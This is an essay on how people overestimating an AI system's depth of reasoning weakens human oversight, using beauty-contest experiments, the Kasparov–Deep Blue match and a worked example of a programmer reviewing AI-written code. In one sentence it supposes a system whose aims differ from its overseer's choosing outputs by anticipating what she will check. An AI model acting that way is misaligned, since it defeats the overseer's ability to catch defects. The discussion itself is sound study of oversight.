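# How overestimating an AI system's depth of reasoning affects human oversight

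## Depth of reasoning and the decisions an overseer makes

In human oversight of an AI system, a person, the overseer, can accept, check or override what the system produces. Much of the value of oversight depends on what she does with outputs she cannot fully follow. Suppose a coding assistant has rewritten the part of a payment service that retries failed transactions, and the overseer, a programmer, is reviewing several hundred new lines. The tests pass and she understands most of the code, but one stretch handles two simultaneous retries in a way she would not have thought of. She can accept the change. She can spend effort checking whether it is right before accepting it, perhaps by writing a test for the case that puzzles her. Or she can override the assistant and put in a simpler version of her own.

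The odd stretch of code may solve a problem she has not noticed, or it may be a silent defect, an error that passes the visible tests and that only inspection or a targeted test would uncover. Her choice depends partly on how deeply she thinks the system reasoned when it produced those lines. If she believes it worked through cases that she has not, she has a reason for deference, which means accepting its output over her own judgement or without forming one. If she has overestimated its reasoning and the code is defective, deferring lets the defect into the payment service.

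Researchers in behavioural game theory, the experimental study of how people play games of strategy, have measured similar beliefs since the 1990s. Their subjects played against other people and, more recently, against language models. Hardly any of the subjects supervised anything, so any conclusion about oversight drawn from these games is an inference. The games are still a good place to start because depth of reasoning has an exact definition in them, and anyone can calculate how much a wrong belief about it reduces a player's payoff.

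### The beauty contest

In a beauty contest, each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction p (often two thirds) of the average. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 likened the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will find the prettiest, regardless of their own taste.

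When p = 2/3, players who give the others no thought might pick anything, and their guesses will average about 50. Someone who expects this should guess two thirds of 50, or 33.3. Someone who expects everybody else to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and the next steps lead to 14.8 and 9.9. At each step, a player considers what the others will do, given what they expect of her. The number of such steps she carries out is her depth of reasoning. In the level-k model of play, a level-0 player does not reason strategically, and a level-k player best-responds to level k−1, meaning that she makes the best choice against people exactly one level below her. In the contest she guesses 50 × p^k.

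When p is below 1, each further step of reasoning leads to a lower guess, approaching 0. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone, is for everyone to choose 0. If the highest number anyone chose were positive, the target (p times the average) would be below it, and whoever chose that number could improve her chances by going lower. But a player who guesses 0 because of this argument is betting that everyone else has followed it too, and that they all expect the same of one another.

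People do not play this way the first time they play the game. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran it with groups of 15 to 18 people who sat far apart in a classroom. Four groups, 67 people in all, played with p = 2/3, three groups with p = 1/2 and three with p = 4/3. Every group played four rounds. The winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks, about $13, and the others received nothing. After each round, all the numbers, their mean and the target were written on the blackboard.

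First-round guesses averaged 27.05 at p = 1/2, 36.73 at p = 2/3 and 60.12 at p = 4/3, where each step of the ladder raises the guess. Nobody chose 0 in the sessions with p below 1. Nearly half the guesses in those sessions were close to the first or second step, and no more than a tenth were at the third step or beyond. At p = 2/3 the best guess would have been about 25, so a player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost to people who stopped after two steps.

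Guesses fell over the next three rounds, but Nagel found that players were not thinking further ahead. Counted from the previous round's mean, the most common depth stayed at two steps, so players were reasoning about as far as before from a lower starting number. A simpler rule explained the changes better: players who had overshot the target cut their next guess by more, and those who had undershot cut it by less. About 73% of the adjustments fitted that rule. Players got closer to the equilibrium because they saw the results of each round.

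### Players who expect a mixture

The level-k model has an awkward feature. A level-5 player believes that everybody else is at level 4, although she must have noticed that some people are not thinking at all. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player best-respond to a mixture of all the levels below her own. In their cognitive hierarchy model the true share of level-k players in the population follows a Poisson distribution,

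f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player judges the relative shares of the lower levels correctly, but she leaves out anyone who thinks as far as she does or further. The share she assigns to level h is therefore

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h below k.

With τ = 1.5, about 22.3% of people are at level 0 and 33.5% at level 1. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at one of these two levels, so she rescales the shares to 40% and 60%. She then expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. Guesses at higher levels, calculated the same way, flatten out well above zero because every player above level 0 still expects some level-0 players in the group.

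| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A population of this kind would average about 33.5, within the range of 20 to 35 that Camerer and colleagues give as typical of the experiments. A τ of about 1.5 also fits many other games, but it varies with the players. They estimated 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In a variant of the contest with a different equilibrium, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate. They took this as a clue that people weigh the effort of further thought against what it might earn them, though players may also have expected their opponents to try harder for $4.

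### Own depth, believed depth and actual depth

So far "depth" has meant three things that an account of oversight has to distinguish. A person's own depth is the number of steps of reasoning she can take herself. The other party's actual depth is the number it takes. Researchers can estimate this for a machine much as they do for a person, and *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) put six older language models at average levels of roughly 0.4 to 1.3. Believed depth is the number of steps the person thinks the other party takes. Over-crediting occurs when believed depth exceeds actual depth on the task at hand.

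A player's choice directly reveals only her behavioural level, which may be lower than her own depth of reasoning if she expects her opponents to reason less deeply. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) gives the example of someone who understands five steps but plays at level 3 because she thinks her opponent will play at level 2. In the beauty contest, a guess of 14.8 could come from her or from somebody who could reason no further than the third step. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) points out that researchers have used "level-k" to mean both a limit on a player's reasoning and a belief about her opponents. The paper rebuilds the standard models with players who can reason without limit and differ only in their beliefs about others. This shows that an experimenter can coherently interpret fitted levels as beliefs about opponents, but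 not that the interpretation is true of any particular group of subjects.

To find out which it is, Alaoui and Penta used a simpler game. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other earns a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and a tie earns a bonus of 10. A level-1 player names 19, a level-2 player names 18, and so on. After a first trial, some subjects got a game theory lesson that did not cover how people usually play, and then played against people who had not had the lesson. A subject who had stayed at level 3 only because of her beliefs about her opponents should not change her number after the lesson, so a move to a lower number would show that her own understanding had limited her. In experiments with 180 students in Barcelona, their own depth of reasoning limited a large fraction of subjects when they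 faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated. Beliefs about opponents also affected choices, and the two factors interacted.

Of these conditions, facing someone who seems more sophisticated than oneself is probably the closest to an overseer's position, but the two standard models leave it out. In both the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, a player always believes that the others reason less deeply than she does. She can still overestimate them, as a level-5 player does when she treats random guessers as level 4. Some later models relax this assumption. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016), for example, separates a player's own depth of reasoning from her beliefs about her opponent's limits.

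A harsher criticism is that fitted levels may be very little evidence of what players believe. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, collected players' beliefs alongside their choices and found that the beliefs contradicted the level-k model in every game they report. They also show how easily the model fits. In one simple game with two options, level-1 players all choose A and level-2 players all choose B, so a researcher free to set the shares of the two levels can reproduce any split between A and B. If a Poisson formula sets the shares instead, the share choosing A must lie between one half and five eighths. Goeree and García-Pola are promoting a rival theory, but this arithmetic does not depend on it. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, are far more favourable to these models and report that most people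 take one to three steps, yet they too list overfitting and the stability of estimates from game to game among the questions that need more work. A fitted level is therefore fairly weak evidence of what a player believed about her opponent. Experiments that elicit beliefs directly, or that change only the opponent, deserve more weight.

### What a wrong belief costs

In a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, the best guess is about 33 if a large group averages 50. A player who assumes the others reason with full depth guesses 0 and misses by 33. Her only error is her belief about the others, and she may well be the most able person in the room. Overestimating them less leads to a smaller miss. If she thinks they have each taken one step of reasoning, she guesses 22.2 and misses by 11, and if she thinks they have taken two, she misses by 18.5. Underestimating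 them is no safer. If the group averages 22.2, the best guess is 14.8, but a player who thinks the others are guessing randomly chooses 33.3.

The data that Camerer and colleagues compiled include something close to the extreme case. Among 136 game theorists, the most common guess was 0, but the average was 19.1, so the best guess was about 13. Some of those who chose 0 may only have wanted to show that they knew the theorem. But 0 was a poor choice for winning the prize, and they were able to think of it because of their training.

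The effect of overestimating other players' reasoning depends on the size of the group. When only two people play, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 can never lose. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, shows that every player from level 1 upwards should then choose 0, whatever mixture of lower levels she expects. Overestimating the opponent therefore does no harm in the two-player game. In groups as large as Nagel's, if the others average 50, a player who guesses 0 lowers the target only from about 33 to 31, so she still misses it by about 31 points.

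An overseer's position seems to have the same feature, though this is an inference. If the programmer overestimates her assistant's reasoning but the odd-looking code happens to be right, her mistake does no harm and saves her an afternoon. It does harm when an accurate belief would have led her to check the code and the check would have found a problem. How often this happens depends on the system and the task, and can't be determined from a guessing game.

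### From opponents to supervised systems

The games resemble oversight mainly in their structure. Like a player, an overseer acts on a belief about how far another party has reasoned, and she can be wrong about that even if she gets everything else right. Her behaviour is also as ambiguous as a guess of 14.8. If she accepts an output without checking it, nobody can tell from that alone what she believed about the system.

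The comparison is weakest on payoffs. A beauty contest has one prize, so an opponent's gain is the player's loss, whereas a supervised system may share the overseer's aim, or at least have no stake in her failing. This difference could reverse the effect of believing that the other party reasons deeply. A player who learns this about her opponents has a reason to think harder, if she can, but an overseer who believes it about her assistant has a reason to check less. The games can show that people form beliefs about depth of reasoning and act on them, but not how strongly such beliefs affect checking, or even in which direction.

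Road traffic lies somewhere in between, since drivers have their own goals and are mostly indifferent to each other's. In *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a controller for a self-driving car that interacts with a human driver. They note that a car that assumes a fixed level of reasoning for the other driver can decide badly when the assumption is wrong, and that a car that treats the other driver as an adversary can become far too cautious. Their controller starts with probabilities over the possible levels and revises them as it observes the other car. So a wrong estimate of reasoning depth can lead to bad decisions even without direct conflict. However, the controller was tested in simulation, the machine is the one estimating the human's depth of reasoning, and, unlike an overseer, it has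 no authority over the other driver.

In these models, "depth" refers only to reasoning about other people's reasoning, whereas the programmer mostly wants to know whether the assistant thought the problem through, which is a matter of problem-solving skill. A program could prove a difficult theorem without any strategic reasoning, and a good bluffer may be bad at algebra. Evidence that people overestimate a system's strategic depth therefore bears on code review only if it also leads them to overestimate how thoroughly the system works through problems. That seems plausible, but it needs its own evidence. Strategic depth does apply directly in one situation, when a system's aims differ from the overseer's and it chooses outputs by anticipating what she will look at.

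Two further differences concern information. A player in the contest cannot see the other guesses before committing to her own, whereas an overseer can, with some effort, check her belief against evidence. Nagel's subjects also saw the results after every round and adjusted their guesses, while an overseer who accepts a silent defect may not learn of it for months. Crawford and colleagues offer level-k models chiefly for first encounters and for situations with few useful precedents, because experience tends to bring play towards equilibrium. The models should therefore fit an overseer's first week with a new system better than her hundredth review, unless feedback is so rare that she has learned little by then.

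There are three main explanations for why an overseer stops checking. The first is that she thinks the system reasons more deeply than it does, so she sees no need to check. The second is that she cannot follow the output well enough to test it, whatever she believes about the system. The third is that checking seems to take more effort than it is worth, so even a skilled overseer with accurate beliefs would often skip it. In all three cases the overseer accepts the output, and more than one explanation may apply to the same person. To separate them, an experimenter has to correct what overseers believe about the system, extend what they can follow, or reduce the effort of checking, changing only one of these at a time, and then see whether overseers start checking again.

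## The case that people credit AI with more depth than it has

For overestimation to be a common reason that overseers stop checking, people must believe that AI systems reason more deeply than the systems actually do. They must also keep believing this after seeing some of the systems' mistakes, which could teach them otherwise. A laboratory experiment with students bears on whether people hold the belief. A simple probability argument and a famous chess match provide evidence that the belief can persist despite mistakes.

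### What students expected of ChatGPT and Claude

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played the beauty contest against people and against language models. Most of the students studied quantitative subjects other than economics, and only five had seen the game or a similar one before. They first played six versions against others in the room, in random order, including a three-player game with p = 2/3 and a £3 prize that tied winners shared. Later they played that three-player game again, with instructions that named ChatGPT and Claude as the two opponents. Nobody saw any results until the end. Because every student played both versions, Barak and Costa-Gomes could compare each student's guess against people with their guess against the models.

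The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models (p = 0.004, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large). Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average. About 38% guessed higher, by 7.3 points on average, and the rest guessed the same against both. Three students (4.2%) chose 0 against people, and 11 (15.3%) chose it against the models. Those zeros account for much of the gap. Without them, the averages are 30.5 and 27.2.

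In the standard contest, one step of reasoning lowers a player's guess from 33.3 to 22.2, so a drop from 29 to 23 is about half a step. Most students apparently expected the models to play like people or slightly more cleverly, while a small group expected them to play the equilibrium.

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices against the models, and report the reasons given by the 11 who chose 0. Six cited the models' ability to reason their way to 0 or their familiarity with such tasks. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that all three players would choose the same number and share the prize. This is a strange expectation, because the prize is £3 however many people split it, and any shared number would do as well as 0. These four credited the models with a motive more than with steps of reasoning, so the clearest evidence of over-crediting comes from six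 of 72 people.

Those six were very wrong about their opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both models chose 50, the average guess of players who give the others no thought. Claude's answer began with a promise to think strategically, considered guesses of 100 and 0, and settled on 50 as a balance between them. ChatGPT's answer recommended the middle of the range and called this strategy the "centipede game", which is the name of a different game. Both answers read like strategic reasoning, but the choices were at level 0. The students saw neither answer before they guessed.

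Their mistake cost them nothing. Suppose two opponents choose 50 and a third player chooses x. The average is (100 + x)/3, and two thirds of that gives the target:

T = (200 + 2x) / 9

A guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, so 0 wins. In general, a guess below 50 beats the two 50s if the target falls below the midpoint between x and 50:

(200 + 2x) / 9 < (x + 50) / 2

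This simplifies to x > −10, which is true of every number the rules allow, so any guess below 50 won the whole £3. A student who judged the models correctly and guessed 29, almost exactly on target, earned the same £3 as one who assumed the models reasoned perfectly and guessed 0.

The experiment therefore gives evidence of what people believe about AI, but not of whether the belief does harm. A slightly larger group would have changed that. If a player guesses 0 against four opponents who choose 50, instead of two, the average is 40 and the target is 26.7, so the players who chose 50 win the prize.

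### How far the experiment can be trusted

The most serious weakness is the order of play. Every student played against the models after the human games, and people may guess lower because they have had longer to think about the game. Barak and Costa-Gomes raise this problem themselves. In three of their four sessions, the matching human game came fourth or fifth, so the students had already had some practice. In the other session it came first. Without that session's 18 students, the gap in average guesses shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). The gap in the excluded session must have been around 12 points, as one would expect if practice was lowering the guesses. The rise in guesses of zero is more robust. Among the remaining 54 students, the number guessing zero rose from three to nine, though this also misses the usual 0.05 threshold (p =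 0.066).

The instructions also called the opponents "advanced language models" and repeated "advanced" when naming them. A student with no opinion about chatbots could have formed one from this wording. Overseers presumably hear similar descriptions from the companies that sell these systems, so the wording is not unrealistic, but it leaves unclear how much of the belief the students already held. Barak and Costa-Gomes also did not measure that belief directly. For a two-player game against people, they had students distribute tokens over the guesses they expected from the others. For the models, they had only the students' own guesses and written reasons.

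Barak and Costa-Gomes report that the best strategic reasoners were especially likely to choose 0 against the models, which suggests that ability doesn't protect people from over-crediting AI. That would be bad news for oversight, but the paper's counts are inconsistent. To qualify as a strong reasoner, a student had to choose 0 in at least one two-player contest, respond correctly to guesses she could see, and act consistently with her own predictions about other players. Twelve students (16.7% of the sample) met all three conditions, but the statistical test compares a group of 17 with the other 55, and 17 is the number who met the consistency condition alone. One passage counts four of the 11 zero-choosers as strong reasoners, while the discussion of their reasons counts six. Elsewhere the paper drops 20 students for choosing 0 in either game, but three students chose 0 in one game and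 11 in the other, so there could be at most 14.

Even with the counts sorted out, the result would have another explanation. A student who expected the models to reason well, but could not work out that such reasoning ends at 0, would have picked some other number. The strong reasoners may have expected no more of the models than other students did, but known that those expectations implied choosing 0. For the same reason, the number of zeros could understate how many students overestimated the models.

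The remaining evidence modestly supports the claim that a minority of people expected two language models from 2023 to reason much more deeply than the models did. Both models are long obsolete, and if newer ones reason more deeply, the same expectation could now be accurate.

### How an error comes to look like skill

An overseer sees far more of a system than these students did, including outputs that look wrong. Those outputs may not correct an inflated belief, because she interprets them according to what she already believes about the system. This is the strongest part of the case that people credit AI with too much depth.

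Take the programmer who finds a stretch of code that she would not have thought of. Suppose that faulty code looks inexplicable to her with probability 0.9. Sound code sometimes does too, because a good solution can be unfamiliar, and the probability of that is 0.3. Let e be the share of the assistant's work that she thinks is faulty. Once she has seen something she can't explain, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is an error:

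P(error | unexplained) = 0.9e / [0.9e + 0.3(1 − e)]

If she thinks the assistant errs 10% of the time, she expects 100 of every 1,000 stretches of code to be faulty and 900 to be sound. She expects 90 of the faulty stretches and 270 of the sound ones to look inexplicable, so the chance that an inexplicable stretch is faulty is 90 out of 360, or 25%. If she thinks the assistant errs only 2% of the time, that chance is 18 out of 312, or about 6%.

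She reasons correctly in both cases, and in both the strange code triples the odds of an error. Only her starting belief differs. If the assistant errs 10% of the time but she believes it errs 2% of the time, the risk is one in four and she thinks it is about one in seventeen. If she checks whenever she thinks the risk is above 10%, she will check the code if she starts from 10% and let it through if she starts from 2%.

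Believing that the assistant reasons deeply may also change what she expects good work to look like. If she thinks it sees further than she does, she will expect its sound code to puzzle her often. If she raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.6 and still assumes a 2% error rate, her estimate of the chance that puzzling code contains an error falls to 3%. If she raises it to 0.9, she expects sound code to puzzle her as often as faulty code does, so being puzzled no longer raises her estimate above 2%.

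An error can even increase her respect for the system. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to each of two views of the assistant. On one view, it reasons deeply, errs 2% of the time, and puzzles her with 60% of its sound work. On the other, it is shallow, errs 10% of the time, and puzzles her with 30% of its sound work. A deep assistant would then produce something she can't explain about 61% of the time, and a shallow one 36%. When she finds code she can't explain, her probability that the assistant is deep should rise from 50% to 63%, whether the code is sound or wrong.

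These numbers are illustrative, and others could weaken or reverse the effect. If she expected deep systems to explain themselves well, for example, strange code would lower her estimate of the system's depth. Testing the code would reliably correct her, but she has less reason to test it when her belief in the system's depth makes an error seem unlikely. Experiments on reviewing are needed to establish whether reviewers of AI work accept wrong answers for this reason.

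### Kasparov and Deep Blue

The best-known story of someone mistaking a machine's error for skill comes from chess. In May 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, an IBM computer that examined about 200 million positions a second. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. This time he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

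Depth in chess means how many moves ahead a player looks. It is related to the depth of reasoning in the beauty contest, since looking ahead involves working out the opponent's replies. But a chess computer assumes good replies and does not model what its opponent expects it to do. A player can overestimate either kind of depth.

Retellings often confuse the first two games. Finley, writing in *Wired* in 2012, put the crucial move at the end of the first game or the start of the second, "depending on who's telling the story". World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) places it at move 44 of the second game. The games are easy to confuse because Deep Blue made a mistake on its 44th move in both.

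Deep Blue was already losing game 1, on 3 May, when it reached move 44. A rook check would have prolonged the game, but the computer played a different rook move that lost at once, and the IBM team resigned after Kasparov's reply. Nate Silver describes what supposedly happened next in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, and a blog post, *Computers and Predictions* (2017), summarises his chapter. Kasparov and his assistants repeatedly analysed the move and found that the better-looking alternative led to checkmate in a little over 20 moves. Kasparov inferred that Deep Blue had rejected the alternative because it could see that far. He decided, in Silver's words as quoted by Boyd (2015), that the play "must be a sign of superior intelligence".

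The actual cause seems to have been a bug. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, gave Silver this explanation and repeated it to Foo (2014) for the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He recalled that the computer was calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a random one. Silver's book made the story famous, but another designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had described the bug ten years earlier in *Behind Deep Blue*. Hsu wrote that the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match, and that a colleague fixed the bug on the night after game 1. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt at first dismissed the random move as nonsense, but gave way when another participant quoted Hsu's pages. The only people who vouch for the bug are these two members of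 the Deep Blue team.

The claim that the move changed Kasparov's opinion of the machine has much weaker support. It rests on Silver's reconstruction and on Campbell, who told Foo that he did not know whether his theory was true. Kasparov denied it, telling Foo through his aide Mig Greengard that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play. A champion might not want to admit such an effect, but a report from the time supports his denial. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes him as exuberant after game 1 and says that the computer's play had matched his expectations exactly. In *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, Friedel (2014), who was on Kasparov's team during the match, also sounds doubtful about Silver's version. Hyatt eventually accepted the bug but continued to call its supposed effect on Kasparov "idle speculation".

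Game 2, the next day, is better evidence. Kasparov set a trap that computers usually fell for, offering Deep Blue a chance to win material in exchange for a worse position. Deep Blue declined and played a quiet bishop move that shut down his counterplay. According to Greengard, this was when Kasparov stopped knowing what he was facing. After the match Kasparov wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". The computer's log, which Hyatt reproduces, shows a more ordinary reason for the choice. Deep Blue ranked the queen move that would have won material first until its search reached the eleventh level, where that move's score fell from 55 to 32 and the bishop move, at 37, replaced it. Kasparov's high opinion of the machine was deserved up to this point.

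Then, on move 44, Deep Blue put its king on the wrong square. Kasparov could now have tried for a draw by perpetual check, in which one side keeps checking a king that cannot escape, but he resigned one move later instead. Within two weeks, The Spectator (1997) had printed analysis showing the draw, and Friedel reproduces analysis from the same year by the grandmaster John Nunn that also finds a draw. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn". Schaeffer and Plaat report that the drawing line ran slightly beyond the computer's search, so Deep Blue had missed it as well. Kasparov's assistants told him about the draw over lunch the following day, and he agreed after thinking for five minutes.

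Kasparov later explained that the computer's deep play had impressed him so much that he "didn't think there was any escape". Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and assumed it could not make a mistake that allowed a draw. Greengard similarly told Foo that Kasparov would have tried the line against a person, in case his opponent had miscalculated, but that a computer "gets the benefit of the doubt". This is the programmer's calculation with e close to zero. If Kasparov was sure that the machine did not miscalculate, he had to conclude that a king move that seemed to allow a draw did not really allow one.

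Unlike the students' mistake, Kasparov's had serious consequences. A draw would have earned him half a point, and the match would have ended 3–3 if the other games had gone the same way. His resignation also resembles deference, since he stopped looking for an answer because he supposed the machine had already ruled it out. The analogy is limited, though. Kasparov was playing against the clock and an opponent built to beat him, while the programmer can usually take an afternoon to run a test.

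There are other ways to explain the resignation. Schaeffer and Plaat remark that the draw was apparently too deep for either Kasparov or the computer to see. Kasparov had also been on the defensive for the whole game. A tired player who sees no way out may resign whatever he thinks of his opponent, so the resignation may reflect the limits of Kasparov's own calculation. Greengard's comparison with a human opponent counts against this, but it is an aide's opinion about a hypothetical game.

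After game 3, Kasparov publicly suggested that people might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves. He argued that only the best players in the world could have found the bishop move, and he could not understand how a machine capable of it had then missed an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat call the accusation unsubstantiated, and the log shows how an ordinary search arrived at the move. If he already suspected human help when he resigned, he was giving the computer too little credit and overestimating a grandmaster he imagined was choosing its moves.

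The dates make that somewhat less likely. He made the accusation on 6 May, two days after he resigned, and based it partly on the missed draw, which he had learned about only on 5 May. He could have had a vaguer suspicion at the board, but his resignation fits either belief, since neither a machine that saw 20 moves ahead nor one with a grandmaster's help should have overlooked a simple draw. His later remarks don't settle it either. He repeated the accusation at the final press conference, and about a week later he wrote that game 2 might earn the Deep Blue team a Nobel Prize.

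## The case that players follow the rules and their own limits

An overseer may stop checking when she can no longer follow the output, whatever she believes about the system. Similarly, players in games may choose according to the rules and how far they can think, paying little attention to who the opponent is. Kasparov's resignation is consistent with this account, since he may simply have failed to find the draw. Comparing this account with over-crediting requires a theory in which a person can believe that someone else reasons further than she does, which the two standard models don't allow.

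### A ceiling on believed depth

In the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, each player thinks she reasons more deeply than everyone else. *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy* (Koriyama and Ozkes, 2020) calls this assumption "strong overconfidence". *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer) describes similar beliefs as "downward looking".

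Camerer and colleagues argue that people overlook players who reason more deeply than they do because the brain's limits sometimes keep them from understanding such players. People also overlook players who reason as deeply as they do, because they tend to be overconfident about their relative skill. Camerer and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which players allow for equals, and it fitted five data sets less well.

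The assumption limits how much a person can overestimate another party's reasoning. Someone who takes k steps can believe that the other party takes at most k−1, so she can overestimate it only if it really takes k−2 or fewer. An overseer who takes three steps could think that a one-step system takes two, but if the system took five, she would have to underestimate it. Neither model can describe a programmer who defers to her assistant because it seems to reason more deeply than she does.

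In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) make the same assumption about an experiment in which 80 online workers defended a small simulated network for 40 rounds against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They placed the defender at level 1 and the attacker at level 0 because the defender was human and the attacker was a bot. They do not claim that the workers actually reasoned this way, but under that assumption their analysis cannot distinguish a worker who thought the attacker was brilliant from one who thought it was simple.

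Half the workers also saw forecasts based on a model of the attacker, but the forecasts did not reliably improve their defence. This is consistent with people making little use of information about an opponent, but the evidence is weak because the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, the attacker moved mostly at random in the early rounds, and the workers chose which version to join.

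### Reasoning until the next step costs too much

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta let a player believe that her opponent is more sophisticated than she is. They also explain where her own depth comes from. Each step of reasoning k has a cost c(k), which depends on her ability, and a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs. She keeps going until the next step costs more than it seems to be worth:

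own depth = the smallest k for which c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1)

The player looks only one step ahead, because she can't weigh an insight she hasn't had yet. She may therefore stop just before she would have spotted a pattern that makes the remaining steps easy. Alaoui and Penta use this calculation to describe how depth of reasoning changes with ability and stakes, and do not suppose that people actually do it.

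In Alaoui and Penta's game, two players name numbers from 11 to 20, and a player earns a bonus for naming exactly one less than the other. Suppose the first step of reasoning takes a player effort worth 6 tokens, and each further step takes twice as much as the last. Alaoui and Penta suggest valuing a step at the most she could gain by changing her current choice, across all the numbers her opponent might name. Before she has reasoned at all, her choice is 20. If her opponent named 19, switching to 18 would raise her payoff from 20 to 38 when the bonus is 20, so the first step is worth 18 tokens.

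| Step | Cost | Value with a bonus of 20 | Value with a bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 81 |
| 4 | 48 | 22 | 82 |
| 5 | 96 | 23 | 83 |

With the smaller bonus she stops after two steps, because the third costs 24 and seems to be worth only 21. With the larger bonus she takes four steps.

Her choice also depends on her opponent. If she thinks he will take b steps, her best reply is to play at level b+1, but she can play only at levels she has worked out. In the simplest version of the model, this gives:

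level played = the lower of (own depth) and (believed depth + 1)

Suppose the bonus is 80, so her own depth is 4. If she thinks her opponent takes one step, she plays at level 2 and names 18. If she thinks he takes three, she plays at level 4 and names 16. If she thinks he could take nine, she still names 16, because she can't work out where his extra steps would lead. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, point out that Alaoui and Penta's players end up treating a deeper opponent as if he were one level below them. In the model, a player can overestimate her opponent's depth by any amount, but beyond a certain point the excess doesn't change what she does.

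If the same rule holds for overseers, which is an inference, a small correction to an inflated belief might not change what an overseer does, even if her actions depend on her beliefs. For example, an overseer who can reason four steps deep would act the same after learning that a system takes five steps rather than nine, but would act differently after learning that it takes only one.

Alaoui and Penta assume that a player's own depth of reasoning does not depend on her opponent, so thinking him brilliant makes her neither think harder nor give up sooner. They mention an alternative in which she stops once she believes she has thought further than he has. Neither version covers a case that matters for oversight, in which someone stops thinking because the other party seems to have done the thinking for her.

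Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 students in Barcelona. They divided the students by field of study or by score on a reasoning test, and raised the bonus from 20 tokens to 80. Among humanities students and low scorers, the average choice fell from about 16.9 to 15.6. Among science students and high scorers, it fell to about 17 from between 17.3 and 18.0, depending on the opponent. Changing the opponent had a smaller effect. It shifted the average choice by at most 0.7 tokens with the low bonus and made no clear difference with the high one.

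That pattern fits the view that how deeply people can reason matters more than their beliefs about others, but the bonus rose for both players, so a student could have named a lower number because she expected her opponent to think harder. A student who already considers her opponent the deeper reasoner provides the clearest test, because in the model only an increase in her own depth can then lower her number. Humanities students and low scorers who faced the other group lowered theirs from 16.8 to 15.6. But Alaoui and Penta assumed, without asking them, that these students considered their opponents deeper reasoners. Their later experiment, in which some students had a lesson in game theory, gives better evidence that people reach the limits of their own reasoning.

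A player's choices in a single game are not enough to tell whether they result from limited reasoning or from the player's beliefs about the other players. Liu shows that players with unlimited reasoning and certain shared beliefs about one another generically make the same choices as players in the cognitive hierarchy model.

### Opponents who are equals

Some models allow for equals. In Levin and Zhang's model, a player thinks that each opponent is naive with probability λ and otherwise reasons exactly as she does. In a large beauty contest with p = 2/3, where naive players average 50, her guess x has to be two thirds of the average she expects:

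x = (2/3) × [50λ + (1 − λ)x], which gives x = 100λ / (1 + 2λ)

The more of the other players she thinks are her equals, the closer her guess is to the equilibrium of 0. If she thinks they are all naive, λ is 1 and she guesses 33.3, as a level-1 player does. If she thinks half of them are her equals, she guesses 25, and if she thinks they all are, she guesses 0.

Levin and Zhang fitted λ to data from a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the prize grow. The estimate was highest when students played each other, lowest when chess players played each other, and in between when a student played a chess player. This pattern suggests that people adjusted to their opponents, which would count against the own-limits account. But Levin and Zhang inferred λ from the players' choices, so the pattern may instead have arisen because chess players are better at this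 kind of game.

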